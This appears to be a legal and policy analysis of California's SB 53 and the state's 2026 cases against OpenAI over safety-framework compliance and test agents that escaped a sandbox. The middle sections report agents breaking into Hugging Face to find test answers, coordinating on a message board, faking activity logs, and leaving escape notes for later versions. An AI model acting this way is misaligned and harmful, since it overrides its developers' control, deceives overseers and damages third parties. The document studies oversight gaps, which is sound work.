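OpenAI also used different standards of proof for hacking and autonomy. It rated the model High on hacking ability because it could not rule that rating out. On autonomy, where its tests were worse, it treated a lack of evidence as enough to not rate the model High. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have put the safeguards in place under its own reading of the framework.

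OpenAI also could not easily claim that its other safeguards were sufficient. Its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact, and OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. Its defence therefore rests almost entirely on its argument about autonomy. That argument was harder to make by July, after OpenAI models broke into the company Hugging Face, reportedly operating on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, then asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). Those models were newer, so the break-in doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

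It is also unclear whether SB 53 made the Preparedness Framework binding. Nolan's February article treats the framework's commitments as binding under California law, while the July article calls the framework voluntary. Both could be right, because in May OpenAI published a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it declares to be its framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate in February, but the attorney general would first have to establish that it was the binding document before arguing about the columns in the table.

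### The September complaint

The second accusation avoids that problem because it concerns the document OpenAI itself names as its SB 53 framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026, when it released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported that none of the three system cards had sections matching the new framework's risk categories or mentioned its risk tiers.

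The framework has four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI describes up to three tiers of capability for each category. At the top tier for loss of control, a model can work alone for extended periods, and monitoring its actions and reasoning can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

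OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices align with specific regulations. OpenAI had published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity.

OpenAI did not explicitly promise to publish a tier for each model. It promised to publish "details" of its risk assessments when a model launches, in system cards "or in other reporting". It also said that it would estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI could do all of this without publishing the tiers. Forlini's article also describes tiers in all four categories, but OpenAI has none for harmful manipulation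 because it considers its methods there too exploratory.

The missing tier hardly matters for cyber offence. Tier 3 has nearly the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, so anyone who read that Astra was Critical could work out its tier. The same is true for biological and chemical weapons, where Tier 2 repeats the old definition of High.

The Preparedness Framework has no category called "loss of control", as the Midas Project pointed out, so there is no earlier rating to convert to the new framework. It does track whether models can speed up AI research, which OpenAI counts as one source of loss-of-control risk, but a model could evade its developer's control without improving itself. OpenAI wrote in the new framework that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, and here it left out the qualifier "where appropriate".

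The complaint is strongest on transparency reporting, where it doesn't depend on the tiers. The transparency reports that SB 53 requires must summarise a large developer's catastrophic risk assessments, which can include the risk of a model evading control. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under its framework, it had to publish a summary, and if it made no such assessment, it departed from its stated practice.

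OpenAI could answer that it published the relevant information under other headings. The Astra system card reports tests of whether the model takes unauthorised actions or circumvents controls, and found it significantly less likely to do so than GPT-5.6 Sol. Those results are clearly relevant to loss of control, but a court would have to decide whether scattered test results amount to a summary of a risk assessment. The state seems more likely to win on this question than on the missing tiers, though a win is far from certain.

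### What the attorney general has done

In February a representative of the attorney general's office told Nolan that the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", including those on AI transparency and safety. The office would not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December neither accusation had led to a formal decision under SB 53, although California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in.

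Nolan describes a public accusation, not a complaint filed with the state, and SB 53 gives an outside group no right to an answer. The office may never have examined the February claim. It may be investigating in confidence, which would explain its refusal to comment. Or it may have examined the claim and dropped it, either because it accepted OpenAI's reading or because it found a breach and chose not to pursue it, which is the only one of these possibilities that would be forbearance.

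Other developers would draw a different lesson from each possibility. If the office never looked, it is unlikely to detect their own breaches. If it found a breach and let it go, it is unlikely to punish them. A confidential investigation should not reassure them much, since it only delays the sanction. But developers can't tell which of these is happening, because they see no action in any of them. Since a penalty requires a lawsuit, a decision to enforce would eventually become public, while a decision to drop the matter might never do so. Each month without a lawsuit therefore makes it slightly more likely that the office will not act.

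Even if the office decided not to sue, it could help developers by publishing an explanation of whether the February wording required the safeguards. They would then know how literally to take their own frameworks.

### Enforcing promises that a company writes itself

Most safety laws set a standard that companies must meet, but under SB 53 the company writes much of the standard and is the first to interpret it. Ambiguous wording can help the company, because the attorney general has to prove a violation, which is harder when the text has two plausible readings. California courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a safety framework isn't a contract, and no court has yet decided whether a similar rule applies.

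The company can also rewrite the commitment. OpenAI's May framework has no sentence like the one at the centre of the February dispute. Its tier tables describe abilities and give examples, but they don't assign particular safeguards to any tier. Instead, OpenAI says it implements "appropriate safety mitigations" and tailors them to the model. If GPT-5.3-Codex had come out in June, the Midas Project could not have quoted a matching sentence from OpenAI's SB 53 framework.

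OpenAI may have had innocent reasons for the change. The new document also has to serve as its public safety summary under the EU's Code of Practice, and the more specific Preparedness Framework still exists beside it. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI's legally binding commitments are now looser than those in the Preparedness Framework, which it presents as its own approach, going beyond the law in places.

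In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI decides when a model is Critical and writes the standard that ends the halt, so even this drastic-sounding promise leaves the company in charge. After the July break-in, Johnston thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the Critical threshold, but he conceded that its reference to exploits "of all severity levels" left room for dispute.

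In SB 53's favour, vague promises don't fully protect a company, because the law also bans materially false or misleading statements. A claim such as "we estimate the probability of loss of control" is a statement of fact, and internal documents could show that it was false. The law's good-faith defence covers such statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so in the February dispute it would not be enough for OpenAI to show that it sincerely misread its own table.

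Publication itself also puts some pressure on developers. The Midas Project could make its February case within days because the framework and the system card were both public, and the card contained most of the evidence against OpenAI. In July, critics could hold OpenAI to its written statement that the safeguards became necessary with long-range autonomy. Johnston described the law's floor as low, since it requires companies only to choose a plan, be honest about it and follow it. That also makes a breach harder to excuse. But publicity alone did not persuade OpenAI that its critics were right. In the seven months after the first accusation, it released three more models without the loss-of-control assessment that the Midas Project says was required. It answered both accusations by saying that it was confident in its compliance.

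## The Hugging Face break-in and the limits of SB 53

The accusations of February and September depended on promises that OpenAI had written itself. Developers have less discretion over SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents, because the Legislature defined those incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and the state office that collects the reports concluded that the break-in didn't meet the definition.

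### The break-in

OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It intended the models to stay in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the open internet. They got out, guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might be storing the answers to the test, and broke in. KQED points out in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

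Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and described more than 17,000 automated actions carried out within hours. Some days later, OpenAI said publicly that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had taken part. The news site Forkast put OpenAI's delay at ten days.

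The details came out in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. About 1,200 agents (copies of the models, each working on its own) had found an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the investigators' finding that the agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope".

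OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't establish what OpenAI knew and when. A regulator would need that information to work out when a reporting deadline began.

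In a separate case, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed breakouts within days of the Hugging Face attack. Of the 22 known incidents of this type that *A Competing-Hazards Systematization* sorts by setting, 21 happened before release, in evaluations, internal tests or training, and one involved a model already in use. A reporting rule that leaves out testing would miss nearly all of them.

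### Whether OpenAI had to report it

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits a "critical safety incident" to four kinds of event:

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. A developer's loss of control over a frontier model, again only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.
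4. The use of "deceptive techniques" by a frontier model to "subvert the controls or monitoring" that its developer has in place. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

OpenAI lost control of its models, but the loss-of-control clause doesn't apply because there is no sign that anyone died or was hurt. The clause on model weights doesn't apply either, both for that reason and because the agents were looking for test information rather than weights.

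The catastrophic-risk clause comes a little closer to applying, because the agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded OpenAI's control, and SB 53 recognises both as ways a catastrophe could happen. But nobody was hurt, so the clause would require more than $1 billion in property damage. Nothing public suggests that Hugging Face's losses came near that, and a fall in a company's share value doesn't count.

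The remaining clause, on deception, covers events that raise the risk of harm before any harm occurs, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out. Commentators have mostly dismissed it too quickly. KQED went further than the law's text in saying both that developers must report only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

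The exclusion also doesn't cover all conduct during testing. It applies only to an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, and the escape in the Hugging Face incident was a surprise. In an April test also described by KQED, by contrast, a researcher told an early Mythos model from Anthropic to get out of a closed system and send word back. The exclusion is clearly meant for cases like that, so that developers don't have to file a report each time a model does what a safety test asked of it.

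On this reading, the faked logs were deceptive techniques and the escape subverted OpenAI's controls. The attorney general would still have to show that the episode demonstrated "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and SB 53 doesn't define the baseline for measuring an increase. Hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a real company that they knew was off limits, which is fairly alarming evidence of what such models might do with a more dangerous goal. OpenAI could answer that the agents were after information about a test, that it had removed the usual filters, and that it is unclear whether the agents faked the logs to fool OpenAI or to do better in the evaluation. A court could accept that answer, but the duty to report looks arguable enough that a cautious developer would have filed a report.

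Cal OES disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, including the one about the logs, though he may have known more than the public did. The office kept its position afterwards, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law doesn't aim to make "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't address the argument about deception.

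Snow's view doesn't bind the attorney general or a court, but it would still be awkward for the state to seek a penalty for not reporting an incident that its emergency office had publicly called non-reportable. Other developers can reasonably infer that they face little risk if they don't report a similar escape. If Cal OES is right about the law, there was no violation for the state to overlook.

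OpenAI may have told the state anyway. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and "other government authorities", but KQED didn't identify those authorities in its account of the statement. A report to Cal OES would be confidential, so OpenAI could have filed one without the public knowing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

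Other duties under SB 53 could apply even without a critical safety incident, if a test counts as internal use. For example, OpenAI's safety framework must cover the risk that a model in internal use circumvents oversight, and OpenAI can be penalized for not following the framework. The attorney general opened an investigation into the hack before the state filed its lawsuit in November.

### How the law became so narrow

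Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required the leading developers to undergo annual outside audits of their safety practices and to have a means of shutting their models down. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could create "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature.

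Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. In July Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to carry out their recommendations, as his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes. He had dropped the idea of making developers liable for harm their models cause, and ended one message about the new text with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

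Amendments in the last weeks before the bill passed weakened it further. According to a second analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also required developers to send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments of models used internally, instead of publishing those assessments. Encode, a co-sponsor of the bill, told CalMatters for *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. OpenAI was among the bill's opponents.

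In a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener said that one of those late changes meant the attorney general would no longer have the authority to issue regulations, and that the Department of Technology would instead recommend changes to the Legislature. With that authority, the attorney general might have been able to clarify the deception clause within months of the break-in. Now only a court or a new statute can clarify it.

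Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but unfinished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, because the state could have triggered that bill in several ways. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have put state policy about two years ahead. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that critics were ignoring SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

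Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an incentive to present himself as vindicated. Even if the law would have applied to the break-in, as he claimed, it might not have prevented it. His case for audits is stronger. METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission to investigate and had to accept its limits on what they examined. An auditor with a legal mandate might have been able to refuse those limits.

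### Attempts to strengthen it

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, and require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

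This definition would fit the Hugging Face attack well, but not much else. The day before OpenAI admitted its role in that attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. That escape would probably not qualify, because posting on a public site doesn't necessarily compromise confidential information. Agents that took over OpenAI's own network and went no further would probably not qualify either, although the proposed cybersecurity rules might make such a takeover harder.

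Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, suspected OpenAI of a commercial motive. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, that smaller rivals would struggle to pay for extra monitoring and staff, giving established companies a regulatory "moat", though he also thought the rules might be necessary. OpenAI had made much the same argument when it opposed state rules in 2025, warning that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not. However, SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so a moat would require the Legislature to extend the new rules to smaller companies. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI wanted to look responsible after a humiliating month.

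The Legislature had not amended SB 53 by early December. OpenAI's request came ten days before the end of the 2026 session, which left almost no time for a new bill. Newsom signed two related laws in September: SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. On 18 September he ordered agencies to speed up work on both, and appointed experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws. The order also revived the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

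The recommendations followed on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes a much tougher scheme, with state-written safety standards, mandatory outside testing from training onwards, wider incident reporting and emergency power to order a model shut down. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Even if he succeeds, a new reporting duty would almost certainly apply only to later incidents.

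Eight days before the state's recommendations, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), with Carnegie's Scott Singer as lead writer. The report takes a more patient view of the existing law, defending SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to rules that AI may soon outgrow. It recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also urges care in early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed a safety framework must be, and how officials should triage incident reports.

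The law falls short of the ambition in the report's title. SB 53 relies on developers to design and disclose their own safeguards, but Cal OES can't demand documents to check those disclosures. Better triage won't help if developers don't have to report the most informative incidents. The report's advice may still be taken up. Michael Chen, who co-wrote it, has since joined Cal OES. New York's lawmakers have also copied California's definition of a critical safety incident into their RAISE Act, so the argument about deception could come up there too.

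### Models below the computing threshold

All of this assumes that the model is a "frontier model", which SB 53 defines as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Many leading models may not qualify. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that. He added that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high.

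Most of Anthropic's 2026 models appear to fall outside SB 53's main duties if Kaplan's figures include every stage of training, but a few may be covered if the figures leave some stages out. The statute counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations in its first training run and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26 and count as a frontier model, though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone. The statute doesn't mention the computing that a larger model uses to generate training data for a smaller one, so a developer could argue for leaving it out.

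Parts of SB 53 would still apply to Anthropic, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and Kaplan's "most" suggests that Anthropic has trained one. The company would need a safety framework, but SB 53 requires the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and incident reports to cover only frontier models. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations escaped and killed someone, SB 53 "encourages" its developer to tell the state but does not require it to. The whistleblower protections are broader, since they refer to "foundation models" of any size, so an employee of a frontier developer could still alert the attorney general.

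In practice the gap may be smaller for now, because a developer can apply its framework to every model it makes. But California probably could not enforce a promise about a model below the threshold. The penalty clause covers any failure by a large developer to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", but the statute defines such a framework in terms of catastrophic risk, and catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models.

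The gap will probably widen as training becomes more efficient. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a generally favorable piece from the Reason Foundation, cited a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated a much faster gain of about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that needed 10^26 operations with about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, which is still above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but far below California's.

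In its yearly recommendations, the Department of Technology has to keep SB 53's definition of a frontier model up to date, while favouring tests that companies can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Companies can apply a computing threshold in advance because they plan their training runs, but outsiders would struggle to verify it if Kaplan is right about the public estimates. The attorney general would need OpenAI's training records to prove that SB 53 applied to the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

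## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents in which its agents had escaped from tests. On the front page of the complaint he cites two laws, both much older than SB 53. One bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the other lets public officials act against public nuisances.

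### From the break-in to the filing

Other states reacted before California did. On 3 August, 18 days after Hugging Face announced the breach, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and demanded that it not punish whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out complex cyberattacks until it could show that it could run them safely. They argued that OpenAI had ignored warnings, citing a press report that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints.

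The attorneys general could not use the letter to compel OpenAI to do anything, but they warned that a court might impose sanctions if the company lost or destroyed evidence. They said OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, which most states have in some form. They also asked OpenAI to stop testing, but a developer that doesn't test whether its models can hack won't know which safeguards they need.

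California followed in September, when Attorney General Bonta's office said it was investigating the break-in. At the end of that month, the office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence. It announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), adding that it was also monitoring whether the rest of the AI industry complied with California law. Under general California law, heads of state departments can issue subpoenas before suing anyone, but the department has to ask a court to compel a company that refuses to comply.

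Bonta says OpenAI did not cooperate. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications", and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) treats this alleged obstruction as a main part of the case. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to share information. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

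Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 has no penalty for giving the regulator a poor answer, so Bonta could go to court over either the subpoenas or the whole matter. He sued about seven weeks after announcing the first subpoena, which is too little time to finish a complex investigation, especially of a company that he says withheld most of the evidence. The suit may therefore be partly a way to continue the investigation, since both sides in a lawsuit can demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

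No court step had become public by early December. A week after the filing, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported nothing newer than a newsletter in which Bonta repeated his accusations. The lack of court activity is normal, because a defendant in a California court has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint. OpenAI's response was not due before mid-December. It could then ask the judge to dismiss the case on the ground that the conduct Bonta alleges, even if it happened, doesn't break either law.

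### More than 80 losses of control

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran the tests in an environment that the models could escape. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escapes in the weeks before the attack. He argues that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI is responsible for it, as any company that carelessly tests a dangerous product would be.

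The complaint discloses that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The incidents Bonta describes include attacks on databases of widely used code and on a foreign government's health data, and a case in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The *Competing-Hazards Systematization* covers more than one developer but could sort only 22 known incidents by setting, so the public had probably heard of only a fraction of OpenAI's.

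The number is hard to interpret without the details Bonta says he couldn't get. A "loss of control" might be an attack lasting days or an agent posting a harmless file on a public website. OpenAI may also count more incidents than its competitors because it looks harder for them. But the state learned the number from OpenAI's dealings with a law enforcement office. If OpenAI had sent the same information to Cal OES, the public would not have seen it.

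### What the state must prove about unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The state can win by proving that a practice meets any one of those three descriptions and, despite the law's name, does not have to show that a competitor was harmed.

"Fraudulent" conduct is probably the easiest to prove. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured people it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight, but learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. He can also cite *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which the California Supreme Court allowed a claim under the same law over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories.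 An AI company's safety statements are similar because they also describe how the company operates and help it sell its products.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence, at least for some of its statements. In February it disclosed in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact, so a reader would not have expected staff to catch every escape as it happened. The state will need to identify specific promises that turned out to be false, because courts tend to treat general claims about caring for safety as too vague to deceive anyone.

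"Unfair" is less predictable, because California courts disagree about how to define it in consumer cases. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. Others ask whether the practice violates a policy the Legislature has adopted. SB 53 could help the state under the second approach even if OpenAI never broke it, because it shows that the Legislature wants developers to manage the risk of losing control of their models.

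A practice is "unlawful" if it broke some other law. The Unfair Competition Law treats that breach as a violation of its own, with separate penalties and orders. The state might rely on California's computer-crime law, but that law covers people who access a computer knowingly and without permission, and OpenAI's staff apparently didn't know what their agents were doing. AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026, stops developers from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. This helps the state, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI had the knowledge a particular crime requires.

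The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation. According to the Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, the state wants it from each defendant found responsible. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two defendants together would owe at most $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If a court instead found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

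California courts have sometimes counted in the second way. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation but counted hundreds of thousands of violations, many of them individual brochures and other marketing materials. Courts have not yet counted violations under SB 53. Under the old law, OpenAI therefore faces a smaller penalty per violation but possibly a much larger total.

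### What the state must prove about public nuisance

A public nuisance is a condition that harms the health, property or comfort of a considerable number of people at once, such as a polluted river or a blocked highway. California's definition dates from 1872. The state must show that OpenAI created or helped create such a condition, and that the interference with the public's rights is substantial and unreasonable. To decide whether the interference is unreasonable, a court weighs how serious the harm is against how useful the conduct is.

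The break-in fits this definition poorly, because the main victim was one company and the attack is over. Bonta instead describes OpenAI's whole testing programme as the nuisance. He argues that it endangers every computer connected to the internet, and that governments, businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves against it. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) lists power grids and hospitals among the systems that the state fears rogue agents could disrupt.

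The state will have to persuade a court that a risk of future attacks is already a nuisance. Courts can act before a harm occurs, but they usually want evidence that it is likely. The other incidents are relevant because more than 80 losses of control would suggest that another is likely. OpenAI can reply that it has since fixed the problem. According to the Digital Compliance Bureau, the company says it has strengthened its safeguards, notified the affected organisations and published technical reports.

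Public nuisance claims have succeeded against manufacturers in California before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court held three companies liable because their businesses had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was poisonous. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. But the paint was still on the walls, so the court could see the continuing harm and order the companies to pay to remove the paint. OpenAI's tests leave nothing comparable behind. The lead paint case also took 19 years from first complaint to settlement.

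The nuisance claim is attractive because, if the state wins, a court can order abatement, which means removing the source of the danger. For OpenAI, this could mean stronger isolation for its tests, constant human monitoring, or a halt to some experiments. The Unfair Competition Law also allows injunctions, which are orders to stop or change a practice. Barmann reports that the state wants damages, but the title of the complaint lists civil penalties and "equitable relief", not damages. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

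### Whether the suit uses SB 53

The front page of the complaint lists the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Barmann and Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) also names only those two claims. A separate claim for SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million therefore looks unlikely.

It is unconfirmed whether Bonta's unfair competition claim relies on a breach of SB 53 as the "unlawful" act. The Digital Compliance Bureau calls this an Unfair Competition Law case and not one under an AI statute, but the claim could still rest on SB 53 because that law allows claims based on a breach of almost any other law. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies include its SB 53 safety framework, he would be describing a breach of SB 53. If they don't,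 he may be using them only to show that OpenAI's public statements were false.

Bonta had good reasons to avoid relying on SB 53. He would have to prove that the models exceeded the law's computing threshold, and Cal OES had already said publicly that the break-in wasn't reportable. SB 53 also has a good-faith defence for false statements, whereas a company can break the Unfair Competition Law even if it misleads people in good faith. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for penalties, so a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models would have to come from another law.

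### OpenAI's reply that the state singled it out

Barmann quotes Pusateri's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI", when all the leading AI developers have found the same problem. Pusateri is right that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits including the consumer advocacy organisation Public Citizen filed their own case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they cite reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that another got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia.

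OpenAI's complaint is a weak legal defence, however. A prosecutor who can't sue everyone may start with the worst case, and the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. The complaint matters more for general deterrence, because Anthropic and Google have less reason to change their own tests if they think Bonta sued because of OpenAI's particular history than if they think they could be next.

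The nonprofits have a harder case than the state. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law can't collect civil penalties and must show that the practice cost them money or property, a requirement California voters added in 2004. Neither limit applies to the attorney general. But if the nonprofits' suit survives, it could produce an order against all five developers, which Bonta's suit can't.

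OpenAI also faces a lawsuit from the Florida Attorney General's Office, filed in June, before the break-in. The suit relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on common law, which comes from court decisions. It alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

### The restructuring agreement

Bonta can also put pressure on OpenAI independently of SB 53, because California's attorney general supervises charities and OpenAI began as one. To turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a public mission, OpenAI needed Bonta not to object. His office investigated for a year and a half, then let the plan go ahead in October 2025 in return for concessions. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), he said these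 concessions ensured that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in California.

Under the agreement, a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards for a model, including stopping its release. If OpenAI ignored the agreement, Bonta could go to court. He could also use his general powers over charities, which do not depend on how much computing a model used or whether anyone died. He could ask who on the committee knew about the earlier escapes and what they did about them.

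But a promise to prioritise safety is about as hard to enforce as the vaguest commitments in a safety framework. The break-in happened during testing, so the power to stop a release wouldn't have prevented it. The complaint names the nonprofit as a defendant but does not cite charity law on its front page, so Bonta seems to be holding this power in reserve.

Earlier in 2026 the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to check whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments, according to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group. It also asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The planned sale strengthens Bonta's position, because investors dislike buying into a company whose regulator may reopen the agreement that allowed its current structure.

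### A fast case under old laws

California sued four months after Hugging Face announced the breach. That is quick for a case involving unfamiliar technology and a defendant that, according to the state, withheld evidence. The lawsuit should raise other developers' estimate of *q*, the chance that a detected violation leads to a sanction, at least for serious public incidents. Before November, they could have doubted that California would sue one of its most valuable companies.

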